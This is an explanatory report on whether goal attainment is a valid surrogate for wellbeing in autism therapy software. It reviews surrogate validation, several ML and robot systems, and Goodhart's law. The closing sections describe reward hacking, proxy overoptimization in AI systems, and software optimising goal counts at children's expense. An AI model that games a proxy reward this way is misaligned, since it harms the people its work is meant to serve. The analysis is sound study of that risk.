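Researchers now usually validate a surrogate at two separate levels. In individual-level validation, they check whether people with better surrogate results also have better real outcomes. In trial-level validation, they check whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the real outcome more, which requires many randomised comparisons.

Buyse and colleagues illustrate the difference with breast cancer. In some patients who receive drugs before surgery, the surgeon finds no cancer left. In 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those patients relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But trials in which a new treatment cleared more tumours were hardly more likely to show a reduction in relapse or death. The trial-level R² was 0.03, meaning that the treatments' effects on clearing tumours accounted for only 3% of the variation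 in their effects on relapse or death.

Five invented trials of therapy programmes show what R² measures. Each figure is the difference between a new programme and usual care.

| Trial | Extra goals mastered | Extra wellbeing points if goals are a good surrogate | Extra wellbeing points if they are a poor one |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 0 |
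| E | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Trial-level R² | | 0.86 | 0.01 |

In the last column, wellbeing still rises by one point on average, but the number of extra goals is useless for choosing between the programmes. Someone who looked only at the average might still approve of goals as a target.

There is no agreed threshold. According to Taylor and colleagues, German assessors and a European guidance document treat a correlation of at least 0.85 (an R² of about 0.72) as high. They rank this kind of evidence as the strongest of three levels, followed by a correlation among individuals and then a plausible biological explanation.

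A measure that passes the test can also fail it later. In advanced bowel cancer, the time until a tumour grows was once an excellent surrogate for survival, with an R² of 0.98 across ten trials, but a later analysis of 22 trials found an R² of 0.46. Buyse and colleagues link the fall to the arrival of more treatments for patients whose tumours had grown. Cholesterol has a similar limit as a surrogate, because lowering it with statins predicts fewer deaths from heart disease more reliably than lowering it with fibrates, another class of drugs.

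Two recent standards make such evidence easier to check. ReSEEM is a set of reporting guidelines for analyses that pool trials to evaluate a surrogate. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* asks researchers planning a new trial to justify their choice of surrogate. Among its examples, a protocol that cites only a correlation falls short, while one that cites pooled trials of blood pressure drugs is much better.

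Many surrogates in use have no such support. Joshua Wallach and colleagues looked at 37 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists for trials in chronic diseases. For 22 (59%), they found no published analysis that pooled trials, Emory University reports. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examines 37 surrogates in British decisions about cancer drugs. Companies or assessors cited randomised trials for 11, observational studies for seven, clinical opinion for 12 and no evidence for the other seven. These reviews count only whether evidence exists, so fewer surrogates would probably pass than have evidence.

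### When every goal helps and the programme still harms

Suppose that in usual care, each extra goal a child masters adds one point of wellbeing. With a new drill programme, the child masters four more goals, but the long sessions also take away rest and play, which lowers wellbeing by six points.

Change in wellbeing = (4 × 1) − 6 = −2

Children can attain more goals and benefit from each one, yet still end up worse off. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) formally defines it as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate (here, goal attainment) on average, and the surrogate improves the outcome (wellbeing) on average, but the treatment makes the outcome worse on average.

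*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together rule the paradox out. In terms of goals and wellbeing, they are:

- Children who master more goals tend to have higher wellbeing.
- The programme makes it at least as likely that a child will pass any given number of goals.
- Among children with the same number of goals, those in the programme do at least as well as those outside it.

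The drill programme meets the first two conditions but fails the third, because a child who attains six goals in the programme scores six points lower on wellbeing than a child who attains six goals in usual care. A clinic can check the third condition only by measuring wellbeing in the drill programme, which the surrogate was meant to make unnecessary.

Average wellbeing can also rise while particular children are harmed. Suppose lost rest from the drill programme lowers wellbeing by one point for eight children out of ten, and by 12 points for the other two because they find the sessions exhausting. All ten gain four points from their extra goals. Eight are then three points better off and two are eight points worse off, while the average rises by 0.8. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) shows that this can happen even when the treatment makes nobody's surrogate worse and improving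 the surrogate harms nobody.

Mastered goals and wellbeing can also be correlated when mastering goals does nothing for wellbeing, for example because language ability causes both. Suppose that children who speak well master 12 goals because they can follow the lessons, and have a wellbeing score of 60 because they can tell people what they want. Children who speak little master four goals and score 52. The records then show one extra point of wellbeing for each extra goal, as in usual care above. If software helps the second group to master eight goals without improving their language, the correlation predicts a score of 56, but they will stay at 52.

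If the clinic compared only children with similar language scores, the connection between goal attainment and wellbeing would disappear. But the clinic can correct only for causes it has measured, and a calm home or an undiagnosed stomach problem may also affect both. Randomly assigning children to programmes doesn't solve this either, because nobody can randomly assign a child to master eight goals.

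### A video game for attention

EndeavorRx is probably the closest example from adaptive software. It is a video game for children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), a developmental condition that affects attention and self-control. The child tilts a tablet to steer and taps targets, while an algorithm continually adjusts the difficulty to push the child slightly beyond past performance.

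Kollins, DeLoss and colleagues (2020), in *A novel digital intervention for actively reducing severity of paediatric ADHD (STARS-ADHD)*, randomly assigned 348 children aged 8 to 12 to the game EndeavorRx or a digital word game. The children were supposed to play for 25 minutes a day, five days a week, for four weeks. The main outcome was a score on the Test of Variables of Attention (TOVA), a computerised test of sustained attention. It rose by 0.93 with EndeavorRx and 0.03 with the word game. Scores varied widely between children, so the difference was about 0.3 standard deviations.

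The trial also had parents or clinicians rate the children's symptoms and daily difficulties. Catalá-López and Hutton (2020) point out in *Digital health interventions for children with ADHD*, a commentary published with the trial, that EndeavorRx did no better than the word game on any of the secondary outcomes the researchers had specified in advance. Children improved on a screen test after practising on a screen, but the adults' ratings did not reliably differ between the two groups.

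The FDA allowed the game EndeavorRx onto the market in June 2020 but limited what the company could claim. Innolitics' *DEN200026* (2020) reproduces the decision, which permits use to improve attention "as measured by computer-based testing", with the caveat that patients "may not display benefits in typical behavioral symptoms, such as hyperactivity". The FDA considered the risks minimal because the side effects were mostly mild frustration or headaches, and it required that children use the game alongside other care. A similar risk assessment for 30 hours a week of therapy would have to count much more lost time.

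The FDA also noted that children whose attention scores improved did better on reading and maths tests. This correlation between individuals comes from *Effectiveness of a digital therapeutic as adjunct to treatment with medication*, which studied 206 children without a comparison group. Children who were well rested or keen to please on the second test day could have improved on every test.

Later trials in Japan make the attention score look weaker as a surrogate. *Exploratory study of dual‐task digital device in children and adolescents* (Mikami, Miyajima and colleagues, 2025) compared a Japanese version of the game with a simpler one that looked similar but didn't adapt to the child. *Efficacy and safety of SDT‐001, a dual‐task digital device* (Mikami, Miyajima and colleagues, 2025) compared the adaptive game plus usual care with usual care alone.

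| Trial | Comparison | Computerised attention score | Symptom ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | Word game | Better with EndeavorRx | No significant difference |
| Japan, phase 2 | Simpler game without adaptation | No trend in favour of the adaptive game | Down 7.5 points against 6.5, not a significant difference |
| Japan, phase 3 | Usual care, with everyone aware of who had the game | Not among the outcomes | Down 7.0 points against 2.5, a significant difference |

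Symptom ratings fell almost as much with the simple game as with the adaptive one. Mikami and colleagues think the simple game may itself have been a treatment. Hope and extra attention could also explain the results, particularly in phase 3, where the doctors who rated the symptoms could know which children had the game. Of the two quality-of-life scales in phase 3, one rose more in the game group and the other rose more in the usual-care group.

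The broader evidence is somewhat more favourable. *Digital Mental Health*, a 2026 review, cites an analysis of 14 randomised trials of game-based therapies in which parents and teachers reported fewer symptoms than in the comparison groups, but it lists limited transfer to everyday life as a weakness. The FDA kept its caveat when it extended EndeavorRx to ages 8 to 17 in 2023 and when it cleared a similar product for adults in 2025. *Efficacy and Safety of a Video Game–Like Digital Therapy Intervention*, a Chinese study from January 2026, still uses the surrogate, the attention score, as its main outcome.

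If goal-setting software were labelled as carefully, its maker would promise that the child will master more goals, as the clinic records them, but warn that the child's wellbeing may not improve.

### What it would take to validate goal attainment

Goal attainment has some support as a stand-in for wellbeing at the lowest of the three levels of evidence. It is plausible that asking for a break makes Sam's life better, but much less plausible that keeping still does. The evidence about individuals is weak. Choi and colleagues found almost no connection between goal attainment and everyday skills, and they did not measure wellbeing. The Forta study had repeat quality-of-life scores from only three families. Neither study compared programmes that raised goal attainment by different amounts, so neither provides trial-level evidence.

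A clinic's routine records can also hide a link between goal attainment and wellbeing. Poor scores prompt the analyst to look for a cause, such as an ear infection or a task that is far too hard, and the help that follows may improve the child's life. Buyse and colleagues describe the same problem in cancer care, where doctors treat patients more aggressively after a poor early result. They warn that this can hide the connection between even a perfect surrogate and survival.

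A proper study would need many randomised comparisons. Taylor and colleagues accept a single large trial if researchers compare the effects across its sites, so 20 clinics could take part in one trial. Each clinic would randomly assign children to goals that an analyst chose alone or goals that software recommended. Independent observers would score the goals using the same definitions at every clinic. People who didn't know which group a child was in would measure wellbeing and record harm during the programme and again some months after it ended. Each clinic would then contribute two numbers, the difference between its groups in goal attainment and the difference in wellbeing.

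This test would need a very large number of children. Suppose wellbeing scores have a standard deviation of ten points and the software typically changes them by two. With 20 children in each group, the difference measured at each clinic would have a standard error of about 3.2 points, which is larger than the effect itself. Reducing that to one point would take 200 children in each group, or 8,000 across the 20 clinics. That is nearly twice the number of referred children from whom Choi and colleagues drew their sample.

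Testing directly whether one piece of software improves wellbeing would take much less work than validating goal attainment as a surrogate. A trial with about 800 children would have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point effect. Validating the surrogate is worth the extra effort only if people will then rely on it for many later decisions, as kidney researchers do with GFR. Goal-setting software may change too often for that. A new version that chooses goals differently resembles a new class of drug, and the old validation may not apply to it. If the software selects easy goals or easy moments, that could also weaken a link between goal attainment and wellbeing that held when analysts made the choices.

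### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Some recorded goals are worth achieving for their own sake, unlike a regular heartbeat, which matters to a heart patient only as a means of staying alive. If Sam learns to tell an adult that a tooth hurts, Sam gains some control over what happens to their own body. We can justify teaching that without a trial of 8,000 children, just as we can justify giving a child glasses without one.

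For a goal like this, a team can ask simpler questions. Does Sam report pain at home and at school, to people who did not teach the skill? Do the adults then look for the cause? What did Sam go through to learn it? The answers can still reveal a problem, for instance if Sam says "hurt" only when a technician holds up a picture of a tooth.

Other goals matter only for what they lead to, so they do need evidence that they improve wellbeing. Sitting in a group for ten minutes may lead to friendships, or it may just be boring. A total counts this goal and reporting pain equally, so the value of one doesn't show that the total reflects wellbeing. Blood pressure also has the same units in every patient, whereas goals differ so much between clinics that a study validating one clinic's goals might not apply to another's.

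Wellbeing is also harder to measure than deaths, because a wellbeing questionnaire is itself an imperfect stand-in. If the goal scores have a reliability of 0.7 and the wellbeing scores 0.6, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce an observed correlation across children of only √(0.7 × 0.6), or about 0.65. A low correlation therefore doesn't prove that goals are useless. Averaging over hundreds of children removes much of this noise, which is another reason to compare programmes as well as individuals.

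Finally, kidney treatments that don't change GFR rarely prevent kidney failure, so researchers who track only GFR miss few treatments that work. A clinic that tracked only goals would miss more of what helps, because headphones, a shorter day or a kinder technician could improve Sam's wellbeing without changing the goal count.

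## What current software is built to maximise

Companies and researchers already build software to maximise goal attainment, though little evidence supports it as a stand-in for wellbeing. Other systems are designed to agree with therapists, or to keep a child working at the hardest level they can manage. Some systems only forecast results, some recommend goals or hours of therapy, and a few change a session in progress.

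Software can acquire an objective at two stages. During training, an algorithm adjusts a model to reduce an error, such as the gap between predicted and actual goals mastered. Later, somebody may use the model to make a choice. Suppose a model predicts that Sam will master five goals in six months with 10 hours of therapy a week, eight with 20, and nine with 30 or 40. The model is only forecasting, but if a program then picks the option with the most predicted goals, that program is maximising goal attainment, although nobody trained it to.

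### Predicting how many goals a person will master

RethinkFirst, a US company that sells software to ABA providers and health plans, has built a forecasting model from the records of 31,294 autistic people at 615 ABA companies. The preprint *An Artificial Intelligence Driven System to Predict ASD Outcomes in ABA* (Cox, D'Ambrosio and Pagliaro, 2023) describes the model's 48 inputs, which cover the therapy and its hours, the goals, and the person. The model predicts the number of goals mastered.

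A simple linear model reached an R² of 0.90, with an average error of 1.30. Machine learning raised the R² to 0.99 and reduced the average error to 1.04. Unexplained variation therefore fell by nine-tenths, but the average error fell by only a fifth. R² gives extra weight to large errors, so most of the improvement probably came from better predictions for a few people whose results the linear model had predicted badly.

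An R² of 0.99 is less surprising when a model predicts how many goals a child will master than when it predicts how the child will develop. If the inputs include the number of goals in the plan, the model can predict that a child with 50 goals will probably master more than a child with ten. *Predicting Behavioral Target Mastery With Age, Intensity and Duration, Open Targets* (Peterson, Dodson and Strale, 2024) used the number of open targets this way to predict mastery for 100 people. Such a forecast can be accurate without any information about whether the goals were worth teaching.

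Developers can choose other outcomes. Behaviorist Book Club, a website that summarises research for behaviour analysts, describes a 2024 study in which Préfontaine and colleagues predicted adaptive functioning. In a student dissertation from São Paulo, *Using machine learning to manage applied behavior analysis objectives*, Botelho (2025) tried to predict whether each goal would be validated, completed or rejected. Rejected goals could be particularly informative if the record also showed who rejected them and why.

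### Recommending hours and planning treatment

RethinkFirst's tool uses forecasts of patients' progress to recommend weekly hours of therapy. D'Ambrosio's summary of an October 2023 company webinar, *Understanding the Current State of Applied Behavior Analysis*, shows curves of predicted progress against weekly hours for three patients. The tool recommends the number of hours at which each curve levels off, which is 11 for one patient, 26 for another and 40 for the third.

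By that rule, Sam would get 30 hours a week. Compared with 20 hours, that is 260 extra hours over six months for one more goal. The curve doesn't account for what Sam might otherwise do with those hours, or for how tired Sam would be.

The curves also come from records of people who weren't randomly assigned their hours of therapy. Parents with flexible jobs may manage more hours of therapy and also practise more at home, which would make the extra hours look more effective than they are. D'Ambrosio reports that the company found no association between hours and patients' clinical profiles. That makes bias from clinical differences less likely, but it doesn't rule out bias from differences between families.

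According to the webinar, 40% of 14,748 patients were getting too much or too little therapy. Presumably this was judged by the company's own model, in which case the figure can't also be evidence that the model is right. According to a RethinkFirst press release, the tool gives its advice in one-hour steps, which is probably more precise than the data justify.

The company sells both to the health plans that fund therapy hours and to the clinics that request them. RethinkFirst's *RethinkFutures in Action* (2023) offers health plans "cost optimization", and the webinar put the cost of overtreatment at $68,978 per patient per year. Rethink Behavioral Health's *Medical Necessity Assessment* offers clinics a tool to support their requests to funders, and includes a clinic group's testimonial that its analysts now feel more confident discussing those requests. Shared standards may make decisions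 more consistent, but an error common to both tools could go unnoticed in both the request and the review.

Forta's model, which Maharjan and colleagues developed, learns from what analysts prescribed and insurers authorised rather than from patients' progress. It sorts people into comprehensive programmes, with more than 20 hours a week, and focused ones, with fewer hours and goals. Its inputs are 30 items from the form that families complete before treatment. The most influential are whether the person can bathe, their age, and how many hours of ABA they have already had. The algorithm, XGBoost, builds 100 small decision trees in turn, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

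The researchers kept back 71 records for the final test.

| | Model recommended comprehensive | Model recommended focused |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst prescribed comprehensive | 15 | 4 |
| Analyst prescribed focused | 10 | 42 |

The model agreed with the analyst in 57 cases (80%). Recommending a focused programme for everyone would have matched the analyst in 52 (73%). A fairer measure is the AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person with a comprehensive programme above one with a focused programme. It was 0.895, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so the model had learned a good deal about how analysts decide. But because past hours are an input, it can repeat an earlier analyst's mistake.

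Most errors were towards more therapy, and the researchers had chosen the cut-off partly with that aim. They argued that too few hours might reduce the benefits of ABA, but surplus hours would not. This argument ignores what the child gives up for the extra sessions. All the researchers were affiliated with Forta, a therapy provider that could earn more from recommendations for more hours.

Montera Health, the company behind Forta, has registered a trial of an expanded version. *Treatment Planning for ABA Employing Auxiliary Tools V2+ (TREAAT2+)* describes a package that recommends hours in ten-hour steps, helps analysts plan treatment and sends them progress reports. Fifteen analysts would receive the whole package at once. Another five would work without it for six months and then receive one tool every six months.

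The trial's main outcomes are the analysts' efficiency, confidence, consistency and satisfaction, and the time they spend on planning. These are worthwhile aims, since about 72% of analysts have significant burnout, according to the record. But a tool could improve all of these outcomes with plans that are quick to write and do nothing for the child. Montera Health's register entry, last updated in November 2024, listed the trial as not yet recruiting, with a planned start of July 2025.

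### Recommending goals to 29 children

In *Machine learning-based ABA treatment recommendation and personalization for autism spectrum disorder* (2022), Kohli and colleagues tested software that recommends the goals themselves. Their data came from 29 children in India, aged two to six, whose parents taught them at home for six months with weekly online help from therapists. The therapists wrote the children's plans under a behaviour analyst's supervision. The researchers examined how closely two algorithms could reproduce those plans, for broad domains, such as requesting, and for the specific targets within them.

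The first algorithm looks for similar children. It represents each child as a list of numbers made up of age, gender, scores on a questionnaire about social difficulties and a total from a checklist of language skills. It compares two lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top line multiplies the matching numbers in the two lists and adds the results. The bottom line divides that sum by the lengths of the lists, so the answer depends on the proportions of the numbers and not their size. The program then finds the three most similar children and offers their goals to the clinician.

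Unless someone rescales the numbers in each child's list first, age hardly affects the similarity score, and children with very different needs can look alike. Suppose Sam's list contains an age of 5, a social score of 70 and a language score of 60. A child half Sam's age with the same two scores would have a similarity of 0.9996. A child of Sam's age with the same social score but half the language score would still have a similarity of 0.95. The study treated anything above 0.5 as strong similarity.

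The second algorithm, collaborative filtering, is the kind that shops and film services use. It starts with a table that has a row for each child and a column for each goal. It gives each child a short list of numbers, x, and each goal another, y, and chooses them to minimise:

Σ c(p − x · y)² + λ(Σ|x|² + Σ|y|²)

Here p is 1 if the goal was in the child's plan and 0 if it was not, and c is the weight given to that entry. The λ term discourages extreme values. The algorithm holds the children's numbers fixed while it improves the goals' numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats until the total stops falling. The researchers hid 20% of the entries to test the result.

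A film service can base c on how often someone watches a film. Kohli and colleagues had no such data, so they used the children's scores for social difficulties. They call the result a preference, but no child or parent had rated a goal, and the model was reproducing therapists' choices. It also used 22 numbers per child for domains and 20 for targets, which makes it easier to fit the peculiarities of the only 29 children in the table.

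| Result | Similar children | Collaborative filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the therapist's domains | 82.9% | 81.9% |
| Agreement with the therapist's targets | 84.1% | 82.3% |
| Recommended domains mastered over six months | 84.0% | 76.9% |
| Recommended targets mastered in months 1–3 | 90.7% | 65.5% |
| Recommended targets mastered in months 4–6 | 90.0% | 55.5% |
| Recommended targets mastered over six months | 90.3% | 58.3% |

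Agreement of over 80% is less impressive than it sounds because many young children's plans contain the same things. Collaborative filtering recommended the same domain for 26 of the 29 children. A program that gave everyone the most popular goals might also have agreed with therapists quite often. The AUROC for the similar-children method was 0.78 to 0.80 for targets but only 0.65 to 0.74 for domains.

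The study defined effectiveness as the share of recommended targets that the child mastered. The large gap between the methods is hard to interpret because they were not judged on equal terms. One drew on the plans of three similar children, while the other made only five recommendations per child, so each success or failure changed a child's score by about 20 percentage points. Kohli and colleagues mention this difference and add that collaborative filtering had little treatment history to use.

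Neither figure shows that following the software's advice would help. Suppose the software would have recommended ten targets for Sam, whose family never used it. The therapist independently chose eight of them, and Sam mastered seven of those eight. Nobody taught the other two targets, so there is no result for them. The seven successes reflect the therapist's choices and the parent's teaching, not the software's advice.

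The 90% would be more persuasive if the children had mastered a clearly smaller share of the targets that the software did not recommend. Even then, the software might just have picked easier targets. Finding out whether its advice helps would take a randomised trial that measured something besides mastery. The paper's review of earlier work describes a similar problem, that systems trained to match prescriptions usually don't account for the real aim, which is a better outcome for the patient.

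### Robots that adapt during a session

Some software acts without an adult approving each step. Clabaugh, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Personalization of an In-Home Socially Assistive Robot for Children With Autism*, placed a small robot called Kiwi in the homes of 17 autistic children aged three to seven, for an average of 41 days. The children played ten kinds of tablet game with Kiwi, most of them early maths, while reinforcement learning adjusted the difficulty and the hints.

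The reward for difficulty was simple. If c is the level of the game, from 1 to 5, then:

- the reward was +c if the child made no more than five mistakes
- the reward was −c if the child made more than five

The program used a method called Q-learning, which kept an estimate of the reward for each of the 50 combinations of game and level and adjusted it after every game. If a child stays within the limit with probability p at level c, the average reward is c(2p − 1). A child who always succeeds at level 3 earns an average of 3, and so does a child who succeeds at level 5 four times out of five. The program would rate these two results equally, even if the child cried after every failure at level 5.

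A separate reward governed the hints. It gave five points when the child stayed within the limit on mistakes, minus a penalty for fuller help. The researchers designed this penalty so that a child's request for help would not lower the program's reward too much.

The children's scores rose by about seven points on each of two standard maths tests, where the average is roughly 100. The study had no comparison group, and all the children were also in full-time education or therapy, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the robot. The program also adapted slowly, taking more than 100 games, or about ten sessions, before the difficulty began to settle.

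Clabaugh and colleagues also measured engagement, although the robot was not rewarded for it. The seven children with usable video were engaged 65% of the time on average. Those who ended up at lower levels were less engaged. The researchers suspect that these children were given too many hard games while the program was still learning. Alternatively, children who are good at maths may enjoy maths games more.

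Other teams have made engagement the reward. Clabaugh and colleagues describe a robot by Velentzas and Khamassi that chose its actions to keep a child engaged in a puzzle, and another by Khamassi and Tzafestas that estimated engagement partly from the child's gaze. Results have been mixed. When Castellano and colleagues trained a robot on a 15-minute interaction to increase engagement, it did no better than one that chose its empathetic responses at random. In some earlier work the reward was the user's emotional state, which is about as close to wellbeing as any of these objectives comes.

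With Kiwi's reward, the robot would make the games harder as long as Sam kept succeeding, even if Sam was bored or upset. An engagement reward would instead favour whatever held Sam's attention, whether or not Sam learned anything. If the robot measured attention by gaze, it would be rewarded for getting Sam to look at it, which would nearly restore the eye-contact goal that Sam's team had dropped.

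### Language models that imitate therapists

Since 2024, researchers have also built therapy systems from language models, the technology behind chatbots. *From Synthesis to Clinical Assistance* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems. ASD-Chat (2024) combined ChatGPT with the language checklist that Kohli and colleagues used. For ASD-iLLM (2025), developers further trained a language model on real therapy dialogues. This kind of training adjusts the model to better predict what the therapist said next, whether or not those words helped the child.

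Lai and colleagues' own system, ASDAgent, appeared in May 2026. Its therapist component is GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, working from detailed instructions. It replies in four steps:

1. It classifies what the child has just said.
2. It picks one of six strategies: instruction, full help, partial help, reinforcement, pause or other.
3. It writes words to carry out that strategy.
4. It deletes anything that belongs to a different strategy.

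It can repeat the last three steps before the child's turn, for example to praise an answer and then ask a new question. It has to pause after an instruction so that it doesn't pile one demand on another.

A second component simulates the child. It randomly picks a type of reply (relevant, irrelevant, repetitive or no response) and then writes something to match. The probability of each type comes from transcripts of real therapy with 83 children, with 70% of the weight on one child's records and 30% on the whole group's. The simulated child can also interrupt.

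The therapist component relies on its instructions and was not trained with these simulated children. The researchers let the two components talk to each other and used the dialogues to train smaller models. Adding the simulated dialogues to real ones made one small model slightly better at matching therapists' strategies (69.8 against 67.5 on a 100-point scale) and two others slightly worse.

The researchers judged the therapist component mainly by how closely it resembled human therapists. One test used KL divergence, which is zero when the proportions are identical, to compare the mix of strategies in simulated conversations with the mix in real ones. ASDAgent scored 0.083, and ordinary GPT-4o scored 0.259 in the same role. The test doesn't measure timing, so a program that praised and instructed as often as a therapist, but always at the wrong moment, could still score zero.

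A stricter test used 46 recorded dialogues with real children. At each turn, the software produced a reply and the researchers compared its strategies with the therapist's. The strategies matched nearly 80% of the time, about seven percentage points more than with ordinary language models. But the children in the recordings were answering the human therapist, so the test doesn't measure how a child would respond to the software.

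Software built to resemble therapists also copies whatever they did badly. The simulation has no category for distress, and "no response" could mean that Sam is thinking, exhausted or frightened. There is also no specific strategy for ending the session when Sam has had enough, though "other" might cover it. Because the system uses only text, it would miss Sam turning away or covering both ears. Lai and colleagues acknowledge the lack of non-verbal signals, say that nobody has yet used ASDAgent with autistic children, and want a therapist to review every suggestion.

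### What is in use and who approves it

| System | What counts as success | Who acts on the output | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| RethinkFirst's hours tool | Predicted progress, up to the point where it levels off | Clinicians and health plans | Commercial product |
| Forta's hours model | Agreement with the programme that analysts prescribed | An analyst | Tested on past records; larger trial planned |
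| Kohli and colleagues' models | Agreement with therapists' goals, and the share of targets mastered | A clinician, who chooses from the suggestions | Tested on past records |
| Kiwi | The hardest level with no more than five mistakes | The robot, during play | Research with 17 children at home |
| ASDAgent | Agreement with therapists' strategies | A therapist, who reviews each suggestion | Not yet used with autistic children |

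Commercial ABA software seems mostly to advise people or do office work. D'Ambrosio says that clinicians and health plans already use RethinkFirst's tool to make recommendations about hours more consistent. BriefGlance's *RethinkBH Unveils AI Dashboard to Steer ABA Practices Proactively* (2026) describes a newer RethinkFirst product that alerts clinics to unsigned session notes and incomplete appointments.

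Software that acts by itself is more common in games. EndeavorRx, the video game for ADHD, continually changes its difficulty without a clinician's input. The Indian platform that Atturu and colleagues studied went further and assigned new goals itself, although the children were also in therapy.

A clinician's approval protects the child only if the clinician can realistically say no. Suppose Sam's analyst thinks 15 hours a week is plenty, but the tool recommends 30. The analyst may know that Sam falls asleep after lunch, which isn't one of the tool's inputs. Overruling the tool takes time and an explanation, while accepting its recommendation takes one click. If the analyst instead wants more hours than the tool recommends, an insurer that relies on the same tool may already regard the lower number as correct.

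### Adaptation rules that people set in advance

Therapy can adapt to a child without software that learns as it goes. Clabaugh and colleagues mention a month-long robot study by Scassellati and colleagues in which the difficulty changed according to past performance and fixed thresholds, which anyone could read before the first session.

Clinical researchers can test such rules in a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial (SMART). Each participant may be randomly assigned more than once, and the later options depend on how the first treatment went. Connie Kasari and colleagues published a well-known example in 2014. It included 61 autistic children aged five to eight who, like Sam, had few spoken words.

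All the children received a play-based communication programme, and a random half also had a speech device from the start. After 12 weeks, the researchers applied a rule they had written beforehand, which classed a child as responding well if at least half of a set of communication measures had improved by 25% or more. Children who were responding well carried on as before. Slow responders who already had the device got more sessions, and the researchers randomly assigned the other slow responders to either more sessions or the speech device. Children who began with the device later communicated spontaneously more often than the others.

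This design assigned the device at random, so it can answer a question that Kohli and colleagues' records could not. It also tests the whole rule, including what happens to children who do badly at first. Kiwi's program, by contrast, changed its choices after every game and ended with a different policy for each child, so there was no single rule for a parent to inspect or another team to repeat.

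Fixed rules have drawbacks too. A child who is miserable in week three may have to wait until week 12 for the planned change, unless the adults step in. A trial of only 61 children can compare just a few rules, whereas software can adjust to details that no researcher thought of. People can also base a rule on a poor measure. Kasari's team judged success by communication, and a child may communicate more without being any happier.

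The same design could test software that recommends goals. Researchers could start every child on goals chosen by an analyst and, after 12 weeks, randomly assign the slow responders to new goals from either the analyst or the software. They would not update the software during the trial, so that everyone knew which version they were testing. They would compare the children's sleep, distress and happiness as well as the goals they mastered.

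## How optimising goal attainment can lower wellbeing

There is no direct evidence from therapy that goal-setting software can make a child's life worse. The argument that it could is based on theory, simulations and experiments with other kinds of AI. These are more useful for understanding how the harm could happen than for estimating how often it would.

### Four ways a measure can fail under pressure

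*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimising a proxy can break its connection with the real goal. They often occur together, but some are much more harmful than others.

The mildest is selecting on noise, which they call regressional Goodhart. Suppose a clinic tries 50 versions of a programme and keeps the one with the highest average score. The winner is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky, perhaps because its technicians were generous scorers. Let W be the true gain in wellbeing, ε the error and S = W + ε the measured gain. If W and ε are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, then:

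E[W | S = s] = s · σW² / (σW² + σε²)

The left side is the average true gain among programmes with a measured gain of s. On the right, σW² and σε² are the variances of the true gains and the errors. If the two variances are equal, programmes with a measured gain of 4 have an average true gain of 2. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this overestimation to the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

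Noise of this kind leads to disappointment but doesn't make the chosen programme worse than the others. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that under these assumptions a higher score always implies a higher expected true value. A clinic can use the formula to discount its results. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this kind of error as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat.

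The assumption of bell curves matters, though. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) gives an example in which huge errors are much more common than huge true values, and the largest errors tend to occur where the true value is low. Selecting ever higher scores then drives the expected true value towards its minimum. A clinic would face something similar if a few technicians greatly inflated their records, mostly for the children who were doing worst.

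A measure can also fail outside the range in which anyone has checked it, which Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal Goodhart. Suppose past records cover children who learned to wait up to two minutes for a break, and those who waited longer coped better in class. Software that earns a point for every increase in waiting time would keep pushing for longer waits beyond two minutes. At twenty minutes, Sam may be in tears, or may have given up on the device and gone back to pushing worksheets away. The relationship between waiting and coping may be a curve that looked straight in the early data, or it may change abruptly at some point.

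Causal Goodhart happens when software acts on something that accompanies wellbeing but doesn't cause it. Children who feel at ease with other people may look at them more and also make more friends. Training Sam to look at people would raise the measure without making Sam feel at ease. Software could also interfere with the measure itself. If the tablet flashed the break symbol every five minutes, Sam might tap it more often, but the taps would no longer show when Sam needed relief.

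In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different aims exploits the measure. In the usual example, which may be a legend, the authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. A clinic that earned a bonus for each mastered goal could let old skills lapse and then reteach them, or take the first measurement on a child's worst day.

### Twelve weeks of Sam's time

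Sam's team dropped still hands and eye contact as goals, but software trained on older plans might recommend them anyway, divided into small steps. Suppose Sam has 12 weeks, works on one goal at a time and masters everything the team teaches. The values below are invented.

| Goal | Weeks needed | Effect on Sam's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a break | 6 | +6 |
| Toothbrushing | 4 | +3 |
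| Hands still at the table, on the carpet and in a queue (three goals) | 2 each | −2 each |
| Eye contact with the technician, the teacher and a grandparent (three goals) | 2 each | −1 each |

Software that maximises the number of goals mastered would choose the six short ones, which exactly fill the 12 weeks. Sam would master six goals and lose nine points of wellbeing. If the team taught only toothbrushing and asking for a break, Sam would master two goals, gain nine points and have two weeks free.

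The goal count is a bad guide only at some levels. This table shows the best result any 12-week plan can achieve for each number of goals.

| Goals mastered | Best plan with that number | Change in wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asking for a break | +6 |
| 2 | Asking for a break, toothbrushing | +9 |
| 3 | Those two and one eye-contact goal | +8 |
| 4 | Asking for a break, three eye-contact goals | +3 |
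| 5 | Toothbrushing, three eye-contact goals, one hands-still goal | −2 |
| 6 | All the short goals | −9 |

Wellbeing rises until the second goal and then falls. It rises at first only because these plans include the best goals available. A program that started with the quickest goals would lower Sam's wellbeing from the first goal.

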